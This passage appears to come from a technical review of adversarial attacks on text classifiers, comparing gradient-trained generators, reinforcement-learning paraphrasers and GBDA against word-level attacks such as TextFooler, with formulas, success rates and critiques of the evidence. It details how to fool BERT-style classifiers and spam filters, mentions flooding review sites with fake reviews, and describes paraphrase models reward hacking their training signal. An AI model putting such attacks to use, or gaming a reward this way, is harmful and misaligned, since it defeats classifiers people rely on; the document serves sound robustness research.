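| TextBugger | 85.1% | 90.5% | 0.05 |
| Trained generator | 87.1% | 92.8% | 0.014 |

The two gradient methods shift the word embeddings in a direction that should change the label, then substitute the nearest real words. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) introduced a token-modification attack of the same name. The attack ranks the words by gradients and tries five changes to each important word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one that looks similar or is close by on the keyboard, and substituting a related word. It keeps the change that lowers the victim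 model's confidence the most.

The generator's lead of about two percentage points is weak evidence that it is the better attack. All eight baseline success rates are identical to those Li and colleagues published for their own convolutional network, so Ren and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the attacks. If so, the two attacks were tested on separately trained classifiers. The lead could also easily be due to chance, because the Rotten Tomatoes test set has only about 1,070 reviews and two points are at most 21 of them.

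The constraints also differed. TextBugger had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original and changed only 4.2% of the words in the IMDB reviews. Ren and colleagues report neither a similarity threshold nor the share of words changed, and their examples contain many changes. In one IMDB review, "I read the novel some years ago" became "I love the book some years ago". They call their rewrites fluent and point out that a grammar checker can easily find TextBugger's misspellings. That criticism is fair, but the generator's grammar isn't reliable either. In another example, "are good sparring partners", said of two actors, became "is magnificent sparring partners".

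TextBugger was also no longer the strongest word-level attack. In July 2019, Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler fooled an LSTM on 99.7% of IMDB reviews, compared with 86.7% for TextBugger.

The speed advantage is more plausible, because the generator needs only one pass through its networks and can process many texts in parallel, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Ren and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds per text for TextBugger, while Li and colleagues say that TextBugger makes hundreds of adversarial texts in one second when it has access to gradients. At under 0.01 seconds per text, it would be faster than the generator.

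Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found a clearer gap in speed with a similar autoencoder in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*. Their generator took 0.03 seconds per text, compared with 0.3 seconds for HotFlip, which uses gradients to replace words, and one second for TextFooler, all on the same type of graphics processor.

None of these times include training, which took Ren and colleagues about one hour on Rotten Tomatoes and three hours on IMDB.

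### Writing without an original

To write a new review, the system draws a random code and adds the chosen class, and the decoder produces words until it reaches an end marker. Generating a review requires no queries to the victim classifier, but an attacker must still send it each review once to find out which ones worked.

The success rate means something different here because there are no original texts to alter. Ren and colleagues generated 50,000 texts for each setting and counted how many the victim assigned to a class other than the one the generator was given. If the generator writes a positive review when it should have written a negative one, and the victim correctly labels it as positive, this counts as a success. A plain VAE without the adversarial loss reached 10.3% on Rotten Tomatoes and 20.1% on IMDB, and some of these texts were probably just unclear. With the adversarial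 loss and the discriminators, the rates rose to 90.2% and 93.9%.

Ren and colleagues therefore also checked 100 texts per setting by hand. They called a text valid if people would assign it to the chosen class and the victim would not. Removing the discriminators had a dramatic effect on this measure:

| Dataset | Discriminators | Success | Valid texts | Perplexity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | with | 90.2% | 75% | 2.79 |
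| Rotten Tomatoes | without | 94.1% | 15% | 7.32 |
| IMDB | with | 93.9% | 73% | 2.88 |
| IMDB | without | 94.3% | 12% | 7.41 |

The generator without discriminators had a slightly higher success rate, but at most 15% of its texts were valid. The easiest way to get a "positive" review labelled as negative is to add words like "bad", which make human readers see it as negative too. With 100 texts per setting, the validity figures could be off by eight or nine percentage points, but that is small compared with the 60-point drop in validity.

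The texts also became much less fluent, with their perplexity score rising from 2.79 to 7.32. This score is the average negative logarithm of each word's probability. If the logarithm is natural, the typical word became about 90 times less probable.

Xu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used an autoencoder to rewrite Yelp reviews. In an early version, two annotators agreed with the original label for only 12% of a small sample of adversarial texts, and could not judge the sentiment of another 80%. Agreement rose to 46% when they set a lower target for confidence in the wrong label, such as 60% instead of 100%. Word embeddings that keep antonyms apart raised it to 64%.

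The last improvement, to 68%, came from copying most of the original and letting the generator choose only the words that most affected the classifier's output. Xu and colleagues explain that a model that writes a text word by word has more trouble staying close to the original than an attack that edits it. Copying most of the text makes the generator behave much like a word-replacement attack. In their tests with human readers, TextFooler's texts were still more natural and closer to the originals, but the generator's texts kept the original sentiment more often.

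### A million generated reviews

A generator that needs no original texts can produce any number of new ones. At 0.014 seconds each, a million take about four hours. Ren and colleagues generated a million texts and found that, on average, less than 18% of the four-word sequences in a text also appeared in the training data, so the generator was not simply copying reviews.

They then tested whether the texts differed from each other, counting a text as unique if no other generated text contained 80% or more of its four-word sequences. Over 70% of the texts were unique by this measure.

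This test is lenient for short texts. A 20-word review contains 17 four-word sequences, and replacing one word in the middle changes four of them, or 24%. Two reviews that differ in a single word can therefore both count as unique. The test is stricter for longer texts, since a 200-word review would need at least ten replaced words to pass. Even so, 700,000 texts that pass are far more than the roughly 8,500 that could come from rewriting each Rotten Tomatoes training review once.

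Ren and colleagues argue that being able to generate many texts also improves their quality. A higher φ makes more of the texts fool the victim classifier but makes them less fluent. An attacker who rewrites a fixed set of reviews has to raise φ to get more adversarial examples, while one who generates reviews from scratch can keep φ low and generate more of them.

Training on these texts can make the classifier more robust. Ren and colleagues added 4,000 generated texts to the Rotten Tomatoes training data and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on other texts from the generator rose from zero to over 90%, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews remained stable. However, it may not resist other attacks. When Xu and colleagues trained a classifier together with their generator, its accuracy against HotFlip rose from 75.3% to 97.1%, but its accuracy against TextFooler rose only from 73.6%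 to 76.5%.

Generating text from scratch is of little use to an attacker with a particular message. A spammer needs to get an advertisement for a certain product past the filter, but an attacker who generates text from a random code controls only its class. The method is better suited to flooding a review site with fake reviews or producing test data for a classifier.

### The victim and the access it requires

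TextCNN was already a weak classifier in 2020. A network of this type labelled 78.1% of the short movie reviews correctly in the experiments by Li and colleagues, while BERT reached 86.0% in the tests of TextFooler. Ren and colleagues chose TextCNN because it was fast and common in industry, and they attacked no larger model.

Texts written for one classifier may not fool a better one. Xu and colleagues trained a generator that lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 96.8% to 77.1%. The same texts lowered BERT's accuracy only to 92.6%, from 97.0% on the original reviews.

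Training the generator also requires full access to the victim, because the gradients of the adversarial loss have to pass through it. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) criticises Xu and colleagues' generator for the same requirement, which it considers unrealistic in practice. TextBugger also used gradients in the comparison above, but a second version needs only confidence scores. With it, Li and colleagues fooled Amazon's sentiment service on 100% of the IMDB reviews they tried, in an average of 4.61 seconds per review.

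A company that tests its own classifier already has the gradients, so the objection doesn't apply to it. But it would have to retrain the generator whenever the classifier changed substantially, whereas a word-replacement search can attack the new version immediately.

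## A paraphrase model trained to attack, tested against nine word-level attacks

Ren and colleagues needed full access to the victim because their training sent gradients through it. Reinforcement learning doesn't need full access, because the attacker only has to see the victim's confidence scores to calculate the reward.

Roth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a paraphrase model to attack text classifiers, then compared it with nine word-level attacks on the same classifiers and texts, under the same constraints. This is probably the most direct published comparison of the two kinds of attack. Two years earlier, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2022) had outlined the method in a short abstract, *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, which gave no success rates.

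The paraphrase model, Parrot, is built on T5, a Google language model that generates output text from input text. Parrot was trained on short texts, so Roth and colleagues used only original texts of at most 32 tokens, or about one sentence.

### The reward and the five constraints

Write f(x)_y for the victim's confidence in the right label y when it reads the original x, and x′ for the paraphrase. The reward r depends on V, the amount of confidence that the paraphrase removes:

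$$V(x,x') = f(x)_y - f(x')_y$$

$$r(x,x') = \max\big(0,\ \min(10,\ 35\,\delta(x,x')\,V(x,x'))\big)$$

The factor δ is 1 if the paraphrase meets all five constraints and 0 if it breaks any of them. Ren and colleagues had added their losses together, so their generator could make up for unrealistic text by fooling the victim more strongly. Multiplying by δ prevents this trade-off.

| Requirement | Automatic test |
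|---|---|
| Same label | A language model puts the probability that the two texts contradict each other below 20% |
| Same meaning | A sentence encoder gives the two texts a similarity of at least 0.8 |
| Acceptable English | A grammar model gives the paraphrase a probability of at least 50% of being acceptable |
| Similar length | The lengths differ by at most 30 characters |
| No added contrast phrase | The paraphrase doesn't start or end with a word like "however", unless the original does |

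Suppose the victim is 95% confident that a review is negative, and a paraphrase that meets the constraints lowers this to 80%. Then V is 0.15 and the reward is 35 × 0.15 = 5.25. A paraphrase that raises the victim's confidence gets a reward of zero.

The reward reaches its maximum of 10 when the confidence falls by about 29 percentage points. In the example, a paraphrase that lowers it to 66% gets the full 10, although the victim still assigns the right label, and one that lowers it to 5% gets the same reward. Because the formula adds nothing for changing the label, the attack may miss some successes on texts where the victim starts out very confident.

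### From the reward to a changed model

The training uses REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. Let π(x′|x) be the probability that the model in training writes the paraphrase x′, and ρ(x′|x) the probability that the unchanged Parrot would have written it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -R(x,x')\,\log \pi(x'|x), \qquad R(x,x') = r(x,x') - b(x) - 0.4\,D_{KL}.$$

If R is positive, minimising the loss makes the paraphrase more likely. If R is negative, it becomes less likely.

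The baseline b(x) is the average reward of 48 paraphrases that the model wrote for the same original when Roth and colleagues last evaluated it. Some originals are easy to attack, and a reward of 5 is unremarkable if most paraphrases of that text get 6. The baseline also lets the model learn from failures. A paraphrase that breaks a constraint gets a reward of zero, which would have no effect in the plain algorithm but becomes negative when the baseline is subtracted. Each update of the baseline takes 48 queries to the victim for every training text, which adds a great deal to the number of queries needed for training.

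The last term penalises the model for drifting away from Parrot, since a model that chases the reward too hard may forget how to write. It is the average of

$$D_{KL} = \log \pi(x'|x) - \log \rho(x'|x),$$

with both logarithms divided by the number of tokens in the paraphrase, so that long sentences don't get a larger penalty.

To continue the example, suppose the baseline is 3 and the difference between the logarithms is 1, so each token is about 2.7 times as likely as under Parrot. Then R = 5.25 − 3 − 0.4 = 1.85, and training makes this paraphrase more likely. If the same paraphrase had failed the grammar test, R would be 0 − 3 − 0.4 = −3.4. The difference would have to reach 25 to cancel a full reward of 10, so the penalty is fairly light, and the constraints probably do more to keep the text sensible.

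Training ends when the success rate on a validation set falls below its running median, or after 100 passes through the training data for movie reviews and 200 for financial news. Using a validation set improves on the 2022 method of Roth and colleagues, who used the test set to decide when to stop, which tends to inflate the results. Runs took between 4 and 64 hours, depending mostly on the number of passes and on how the model generated its 48 paraphrases for each evaluation.

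### Loopholes in the reward

A model trained on a reward often finds unintended ways to score highly, which researchers call reward hacking. The business jargon that Wong's generator wrote is an early example. The spam filter was a Naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each word separately and ignores word order, so a string of harmless words was enough to get a high reward. Wong saw more of this jargon as training went on.

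Roth and colleagues list many such tricks, using a review that says a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". At various points in training, the model changed this to "fails to fail to hit", capitalized random words, repeated "and" until it reached the maximum length, cut the sentence off before the criticism, translated part of it into French and appended a phone number twice.

Two of the five constraints exist only because the model had learned to write very short texts, such as just the film's title, and to soften any sentence by adding "although" at the start or "nonetheless" at the end. Roth and colleagues had to adjust the reward repeatedly before reaching the final version, and no count of queries or hours includes that work. However, they used the same constraints for all three datasets, so an attacker may not have to repeat the work for each new victim.

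Maciąg (2024), in *Fast, fluent, fooling. Teaching machines to mislead text classifiers*, a master's thesis on trained paraphrase attacks, found that existing measures of similarity in meaning don't reliably detect negation. They may rate "fails to hit" and "hit" as nearly the same, even though swapping them reverses the verdict on the film. One remedy the thesis proposes is combining a similarity score with a model that checks whether one text follows from another, much as Roth and colleagues combine their first two constraints. With a poor test of meaning, the attack can turn into style transfer, in which the model changes the tone of the text instead of finding a mistake in the classifier.

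### Success rates and queries

Roth and colleagues tested the trained model on 359 movie reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and 159 sentences from Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news labelled as positive, neutral or negative. They used it to attack small, compressed versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a related language model.

Three of the nine word-level attacks were already published: TextFooler, BAE-R and IGA. BAE-R ranks words the same way as TextFooler but gets its substitutes from a language model, and IGA is a genetic algorithm. Roth and colleagues assembled the other six from the parts in TextAttack.

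| Attack | Success, Rotten Tomatoes | Queries | Success, Financial PhraseBank | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, beam width 2 | 39.6% | 42 | 39.0% | 58 |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| BAE-R | 65.2% | 53 | 60.4% | 76 |
| Language model, beam width 5 | 69.4% | 282 | 69.2% | 290 |
| Embedding, beam width 5 | 79.4% | 327 | 64.8% | 498 |
| Language model, genetic | 69.1% | 425 | 69.2% | 463 |
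| IGA (embedding, genetic) | 86.9% | 512 | 76.1% | 860 |
| Language model, beam width 10 | 77.2% | 790 | 75.5% | 697 |
| Language model with insertions and deletions, beam width 5 | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

With about 50 queries per movie review, the trained paraphraser succeeded on 85.5% of the reviews and TextFooler on 67.7%. The difference of 64 reviews is far too large to be explained by which reviews happened to be in the test set. On the financial sentences, the paraphraser beat the best of the attacks that used few queries by 28 percentage points.

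The attack that used the most queries did better than the paraphraser on movie reviews, with a success rate of 93.9%, but it needed 20 times as many queries. On the financial sentences, it led by only five sentences out of 159, which could well be chance.

That attack also shows how much the allowed edits matter. It uses the same language model, beam width and number of candidates per word as the attack that reached 69.4% on movie reviews. The only difference is that it may also insert and delete words, which raised the success rate by 24.5 points. Doubling both the beam width and the number of candidates, while still only replacing words, raised it by less than 8 points. This fits Yoo and colleagues' earlier finding that the search space matters more than the search algorithm.

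The paraphraser can insert, delete and reorder words freely, so part of its lead over TextFooler probably comes from this larger choice of edits rather than from training. The word-level attacks also could not change the same word twice or change function words, two standard rules that didn't apply to the paraphraser. Many of its paraphrases depend on function words such as "may", "also" and "but".

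Training was still necessary. Before training, Parrot fooled the victim on at most 30.6% of the movie reviews and 21.4% of the financial sentences, also with 48 paraphrases per text.

### How firm the 85.5% is

Roth and colleagues give their highest success rates as 61.9% for movie reviews and 82.0% for financial sentences in their running text, but as 85.5% and 88.1% in their tables. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

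The tables are probably right. Roth and colleagues use the 85.5% again when they compare the model with TextFooler. They also write that training increased the success rate on the financial sentences about eightfold, which fits 88.1% (7.8 times the 11.3% that Parrot achieved with the same way of generating text) better than 82.0% (7.3 times). The lower figures may be left over from an earlier draft. If they were correct, the trained paraphraser would have done worse than TextFooler on movie reviews, but on the financial sentences it would still lead the attacks that need few resources.

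The published figures are also the best of several attempts. For each setting, Roth and colleagues trained the model three times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on the validation set. They then chose the setting with the best test results to compare with other attacks.

The training temperature, which controls how random the paraphrases are during training, matters little here. With the best method of generating text, the two temperatures tested both gave 85.5% on movie reviews, and gave 82.4% and 88.1% on the financial sentences.

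The choice of run is more important. Roth and colleagues report large differences between runs, and some models didn't train properly. Selecting the best of three is a legitimate strategy for an attacker, who can do it without looking at the texts under attack. But three training runs take between 12 and 192 hours in total at the reported speeds, and an attacker who trains only once should expect a lower success rate.

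Results on a third dataset don't have this problem. TREC consists of questions that a classifier sorts into six categories by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a place, a person or a number. Here Roth and colleagues report the average of three runs:

| Attack on TREC | Success, BERT | Queries | Success, DistilBERT | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE-R | 88.5% | 32 | 89.3% | 30 |
| Language model with insertions and deletions | 91.2% | 150 | 94.1% | 130 |
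| Untrained paraphraser | 42.2% | 48 | 47.4% | 48 |
| Trained paraphraser | 95.8% | 48 | 97.9% | 48 |

The trained paraphraser had the highest success rate against both victims, even without picking the best run. But its advantage was much smaller than on the other two datasets because the questions were easy to attack. BAE-R fooled BERT on 88.5% of them with a third fewer queries than the paraphraser.

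Some of the successes are also doubtful. In one example, the paraphraser changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?" The first question asks for a place, but the second could be asking for directions, so its correct category may be different. Roth and colleagues present such examples as linguistically correct, but "How do the Japanese call Japan?" isn't quite correct English. The word-level attacks did no better. BAE-R, for example, produced "or can one find Rider College?" In a more convincing example, the paraphraser turned a question starting with "How can I get" into a request starting with "can someone help me get".

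All these texts are very short. Roth and colleagues also trained on texts of up to 48 tokens, for both movie reviews and questions, and saw no noticeable difference. The Yelp reviews used to test TextFooler were much longer, averaging 152 words. Word-level attacks need more queries for longer texts, while the paraphraser always uses 48 queries, so its advantage would grow if it could still fool the classifier on a long review. Whether it could is unknown. A long review gives the classifier many independent clues, and the paraphraser would have to weaken most of them in a single rewrite.

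### Many examples, but similar ones

On average, 19.6 of the 48 paraphrases of each movie review were successful adversarial examples, as were 27.6 of the 48 paraphrases of each financial sentence. Once the model is trained, each successful example therefore takes about 2.4 queries on the movie reviews and 1.7 on the financial sentences. On TREC, 26.6 paraphrases succeeded against BERT and 28.3 against DistilBERT. Only about two of the untrained model's paraphrases succeeded.

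The variety among these examples depends on the decoding method, which is the procedure for choosing words from the model's probabilities. Roth and colleagues tested four methods. Sampling picks each token at random from the more likely ones. Beam search keeps the 48 most probable partial sentences at every step. The other two are versions of beam search that split the 48 partial sentences into groups and discourage the groups from repeating each other. The low-diversity version uses 6 groups, and the high-diversity version uses 48.

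| Texts and model | Sampling | Beam search | Beam search, low diversity | Beam search, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, untrained | 30.6% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 24.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, trained at 0.85 | 41.8% | 85.5% | 43.2% | 66.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, trained at 1.15 | 46.8% | 85.5% | 57.7% | 37.3% |
| Financial PhraseBank, untrained | 20.8% | 11.3% | 13.2% | 21.4% |
| Financial PhraseBank, trained at 0.85 | 72.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 76.1% |
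| Financial PhraseBank, trained at 1.15 | 83.6% | 88.1% | 79.9% | 77.4% |

The figures 0.85 and 1.15 are the temperatures during training. Beam search had the lowest success rate before training and the highest afterwards. This makes sense because beam search looks for the sentences with the highest probability under the model. For an ordinary paraphraser, these are close copies of the original, which rarely fool the classifier. After training, they are those that earned high rewards.

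The drawback is that the 48 most probable sentences tend to resemble each other. One original is a complaint that a film "suffers from unlikable characters" and from its own "quirky hipness". All eight beam search paraphrases that Roth and colleagues print for it keep this structure and end in "but there is something" or "but there is some". They differ mainly in the middle, where "a self-conscious sense" becomes "an unconscious sense", "an inner sense" or "a feeling".

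The financial examples are even closer. The original is "In addition, the company will reduce a maximum of ten jobs". In the paraphrases, the company "will also see success", "will have success" or will "find success" in reducing jobs, and some versions differ only in a preposition or a full stop. With sampling, the model wrote only four different sentences in 48 attempts at this original, and one of the four differed from another only in misspelling "in reducing" as "inreducing".

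Roth and colleagues suggest that the model learns during training which phrases shift the victim's prediction on many texts, and then inserts them wherever it can. It therefore needs no search for each new text. But they would have preferred paraphrases tailored to each original. Maciąg also found that trained paraphrasers end up producing only a narrow range of rewrites, which makes the examples less useful for retraining the classifier. A classifier that has learned to ignore "but there is something" may be no better at handling other changes.

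To measure diversity, Roth and colleagues grouped similar paraphrases with a clustering algorithm and counted the groups. A paraphrase that fitted no group counted as its own. Low-diversity beam search produced the most groups and sampling the fewest. High-diversity beam search produced fewer groups than its name suggests, probably because many of its sentences were garbled and the algorithm grouped them together. It also produced the least fluent text of the four methods.

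They therefore recommend low-diversity beam search as the best balance of success, diversity and fluency. But with this method the model succeeded on only 57.7% of the movie reviews, 10 points below TextFooler with nearly the same number of queries. The paraphraser beat TextFooler on movie reviews only with plain beam search. High-diversity beam search came close, at 66.0%. On the financial sentences, the paraphraser succeeded far more often than the attacks that use few queries, whichever decoding method it used. An attacker who wants varied examples may have to accept a lower success rate, at least on movie reviews.

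### The human check

The label may no longer be correct for the paraphrases in which a company "will also see success" in cutting jobs, because the original was negative and the new version presents the cuts more favorably.

Roth and colleagues tested this with 41 originals from Financial PhraseBank. Three of the co-authors, one a native English speaker, judged whether each changed text kept its original's sentiment from an investor's point of view. They didn't know which method had produced each text, and the majority judgment counted. Since 48 paraphrases per original would have been too many to read, a program first selected a small, varied set from the successful ones.

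By this test, the trained paraphraser kept the original label in 59% of cases, and the strongest word-level attack kept it in 50%. The untrained paraphraser always kept the label, but it had succeeded on only 18 of the 41 originals. Training made the model's attacks succeed much more often, but its paraphrases became less likely to keep the original label.

With only 41 originals, the difference between 59% and 50% could easily be chance. Roth and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people preferred their model's adversarial examples, but these figures only weakly support that claim. Still, the paraphraser appears not to have achieved its success rate by changing the meaning more often than the word-level attack did. Both percentages are low enough that the success rates in the tables would be far lower if corrected for label preservation.

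The 59% also comes from a different model than the 88.1%. Roth and colleagues did the human check on a run with low-diversity beam search, the method they recommend, while the 88.1% came from ordinary beam search. Nobody checked the labels of the texts from ordinary beam search, or of any texts on Rotten Tomatoes and TREC. The paper mentions that the paraphrases of financial news seemed better than those of movie reviews, probably because the language is simpler, so 59% may be too optimistic for the reviews.

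Holding all the attacks to the same automatic constraints also doesn't guarantee that their texts are equally good. The word-level attacks used the constraints only to discard texts, while the paraphraser trained on them for up to 200 passes and could learn which bad sentences they let through. A larger human check would have been valuable.

### A second trained paraphraser and its use in training classifiers

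Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a similar model, TPRL, but their main aim was to improve the classifiers. They started with FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that Google trained to follow instructions, and first taught it to paraphrase. They kept 96,073 of 560,550 paraphrase pairs, removing pairs whose two texts shared more than half their words or had nearly the same word order, which should discourage the model from making close copies.

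Its reward is the average of two scores. The first is the victim's lack of confidence in the right label, and the second, called mutual implication (MI), measures whether each text follows from the other:

$$r = 0.5\,\big(1 - p(y|x')\big) + 0.5\,\mathrm{MI}(x, x').$$

Kassem and Saad chose mutual implication because ordinary similarity measures can give high scores to sentences with different meanings. One such measure scores "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as very similar, although neither implies the other.

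Averaging the scores can rate useless texts almost as highly as a balanced paraphrase, a problem that the reward of Roth and colleagues avoids. If the victim is 95% confident in its label, an exact copy of the original gets 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.525. An unrelated text that fools the victim completely gets 0.5, and a paraphrase that scores 0.6 on each part gets 0.6. Maciąg proposes a weighted harmonic mean instead, which is low whenever either part is low. With equal weights, the copy would get about 0.1, the unrelated text zero, and the paraphrase still 0.6.

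TPRL trains its generator with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more elaborate algorithm than REINFORCE that limits how much a single update can change the model. It also penalises the generator for drifting from the original paraphraser. Even so, the generator never learned to attack one BERT classifier for hate speech, and its rewards stayed very low.

After training the generator, Kassem and Saad had it paraphrase each classifier's training texts. They discarded paraphrases with a mutual implication score below 0.5, added the rest to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. They did this with five classifiers on up to five datasets, which covered film reviews, news topics, offensive tweets and hate speech.

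Accuracy on ordinary test texts rose in 19 of the 23 reported combinations. The average change was only about half a percentage point, and each classifier seems to have been retrained only once, so many of the individual differences may be noise. Still, the lack of an overall drop is notable, because training on adversarial examples often makes a classifier worse on ordinary texts. The number of added examples was small, averaging 359 for SST-2, a set of movie reviews with 6,920 training texts.

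The five classifiers correctly labelled between 34.7% and 41.5% of TPRL's adversarial texts before retraining, and between 42.3% and 49.2% afterwards. Accuracy rose by about 8 points on average, and DeBERTa improved the most, from 34.7% to 47.8%. All five still got more than half of these texts wrong after retraining. These accuracy figures also count texts that the classifier had already got wrong before the attack, so they aren't comparable with the success rates of Roth and colleagues.

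Training on the examples also helped classifiers other than the one TPRL attacked. Paraphrases written against BERT-large raised DeBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 from 94.9% to 96.2%, slightly more than paraphrases written against DeBERTa itself did. Kassem and Saad call the learned attack universal for this reason. However, they measured whether the examples were useful for training, which doesn't prove that the same texts would fool the other classifier.

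In the one bad failure, retraining RoBERTa-large on examples written against BERT-base lowered its accuracy on offensive tweets from 85.9% to 72.1%. Four classifiers retrained on examples from other attacks also ended up at 72.1%, so these classifiers had probably all learned to give every tweet the same label.

In a human check on SST-2, three annotators judged 100 adversarial texts from three attacks that rewrite whole sentences. TPRL kept the original sentiment in 72% of its 36 texts. An older paraphraser that follows fixed sentence patterns kept it in 51.5%, and an attack that imitates styles such as Shakespeare or the Bible kept it in 32.2%. The 72% isn't directly comparable with the 59% of Roth and colleagues because the texts and instructions were different. With only 36 texts, the true rate could also be 15 points higher or lower. Kassem and Saad didn't include any word-level attacks,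 so their results don't show whether those are better or worse than attacks that rewrite whole sentences.

### Larger models

Parrot has roughly 0.2 billion parameters, and recent work trains much larger models in a similar way. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) to rewrite sentences so that they are harder to translate. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several versions of each sentence, and the training method compares their rewards. The group's average reward serves the same purpose as the baseline b(x), without a separate evaluation. Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, also used GRPO to train a paraphraser with 4 billion parameters, making three passes through 10,000 texts and updating only a small set of added weights.

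## Two methods between the families: a fitted word distribution and an agent that learns replacements

The trained paraphraser of Roth and colleagues may need so few queries because it learned from the victim classifier beforehand, or because it can rewrite text freely. Some attacks learn but only replace words, so comparing them can help separate the two effects.

### A probability for every token at every position

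Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, developed an attack called GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack). They are a different group from the one that developed LBA. GBDA fits a probability distribution to one original text, so that texts drawn from the distribution tend to fool the victim, whereas a word search looks for a single adversarial example.

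The distribution comes from a matrix Θ with a row for each token of the original text and a column for each token in the victim's vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so a review of 20 tokens needs about 610,000 numbers. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities that add up to 1, and the attack draws a token for each position separately. At the start, every number is zero except those for the original tokens, which are 12 or 15. With BERT's vocabulary, these values give each original token an 84% or 99% chance, respectively, of staying in place.

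GBDA then adjusts the numbers by following the victim's gradients, which requires full access to the model. As in the training of Ren and colleagues' generator, the victim receives a weighted mixture of all the tokens. GBDA calculates this mixture with the Gumbel-softmax approximation. The weight of token j at position i is

$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)},$$

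where each g is a random number from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Always taking the token with the largest Θ + g would be the same as drawing from the softmax probabilities. The temperature T controls how closely the mixture approaches that choice. If only two tokens matter and their sums are 3 and 1, they get weights of 88% and 12% at T = 1, but the first gets over 99.99% at T = 0.2.

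The loss that GBDA minimises has three terms:

$$L(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{margin}\big] + \lambda_{lm}\,\mathrm{NLL} + \lambda_{sim}\,(1 - R_{BERT}).$$

The first term falls to zero once the victim's score for a wrong label exceeds its score for the right one by a set margin, and then only the other two terms matter. NLL is large when a language model assigns the text a low probability. R_BERT, known as BERTScore, matches each original token with the most similar token in the changed text, taking context into account.

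Fluency and similarity are only penalties here, so a text can still be quite different from the original if it fools the victim strongly enough. After fitting the matrix, Guo and colleagues accepted any sampled text that the victim mislabelled. Samples produced without the fluency term contained fragments such as "Thecom Commission". Adding the term made them read better, but in one news item "accession talks with Turkey" became "accession talks with Barcelona".

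Another example comes from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like SNLI. The first sentence of the pair says that pesticide levels should stay below official limits "where available". GBDA changed the second from "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the victim's label changed from contradiction to entailment, which may well be the correct label for the new pair.

### The cost of fitting and the transfer to other victims

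The fitting takes 100 steps with ten mixed texts per step, so 1,000 texts pass forwards and backwards through the victim, the language model and the similarity model. Guo and colleagues report that this takes about 20 seconds per adversarial example. Yoo and Qi measured a similar time for TextFooler, about 17 seconds per film review, although the hardware and texts differed. Each original needs its own matrix, so 1,000 originals would take about five and a half hours.

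GBDA then draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one that fools the victim. Its success rates against BERT are 95% to 97% on AG News, Yelp and IMDB.

If the victim's gradients are hidden, the attacker can fit the matrix on a stand-in model. Guo and colleagues used a GPT-2 classifier trained for the same task, then sent up to 1,000 sampled texts per original to BERT. This step needed only BERT's predicted labels. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets. BERT-ATTACK is a ranking attack that takes its substitutes from a language model.

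| Texts | No attack | GBDA fitted on BERT | GBDA fitted on GPT-2 | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% (107) | 10.6% (213) | 12.6% (357) |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% (43) | 5.1% (273) | 6.6% (743) |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% (116) | 11.4% (454) | 13.6% (1,134) |

On all three datasets, the transferred attack left BERT with lower accuracy than the two word searches did, and it used fewer queries. On Yelp, it also did better than fitting on BERT directly, probably because it could draw ten times as many texts and its texts differed more from the originals (average similarity 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the direct attack). On the much shorter second sentences in MNLI, BERT-ATTACK needed 19 queries, compared with 37 for GBDA.

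These counts leave out the 1,000 texts that passed through GPT-2 for each original. Processing them takes computing time, but the victim's operator never sees them. The attacker can reuse a fitted matrix against several victims. Samples from the same GPT-2 matrices lowered the accuracy of three other classifiers on IMDB from about 94–95% to 12–17%, with 149 to 205 queries.

GBDA can therefore produce many candidates for one original, which is one of the advantages of a generator, but it cannot insert, delete or reorder tokens. It is unclear how many of the candidates would be useful, because Guo and colleagues stopped at the first success. GBDA samples the token at each position independently, so the candidates probably combine the same few replacements in different ways.

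GBDA's high success rates may come mainly from the victim's gradients rather than from fitting a distribution. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, also followed the gradients but looked for a single text. Their attack shifts the embeddings of the original tokens, penalises changes to many tokens, and moves each shifted embedding to the nearest real token. It lowered GPT-2's accuracy to 0.4% on AG News and 1.8% on Yelp, compared with 6.6% and 2.9% for GBDA. Its texts were somewhat less similar to the originals, with average scores of 0.87 on both datasets, against 0.90 and 0.94 for GBDA. The fitted distribution is more useful for transfer, where the attacker needs many texts to try.

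GBDA also did less well when other researchers ran it. In *TextGrad* (2022), it fooled BERT on 85.7% of the SST-2 movie reviews, slightly less than BERT-ATTACK's 86.4%. The paper's own attack, also gradient-based and also called TextGrad, reached 93.5%.

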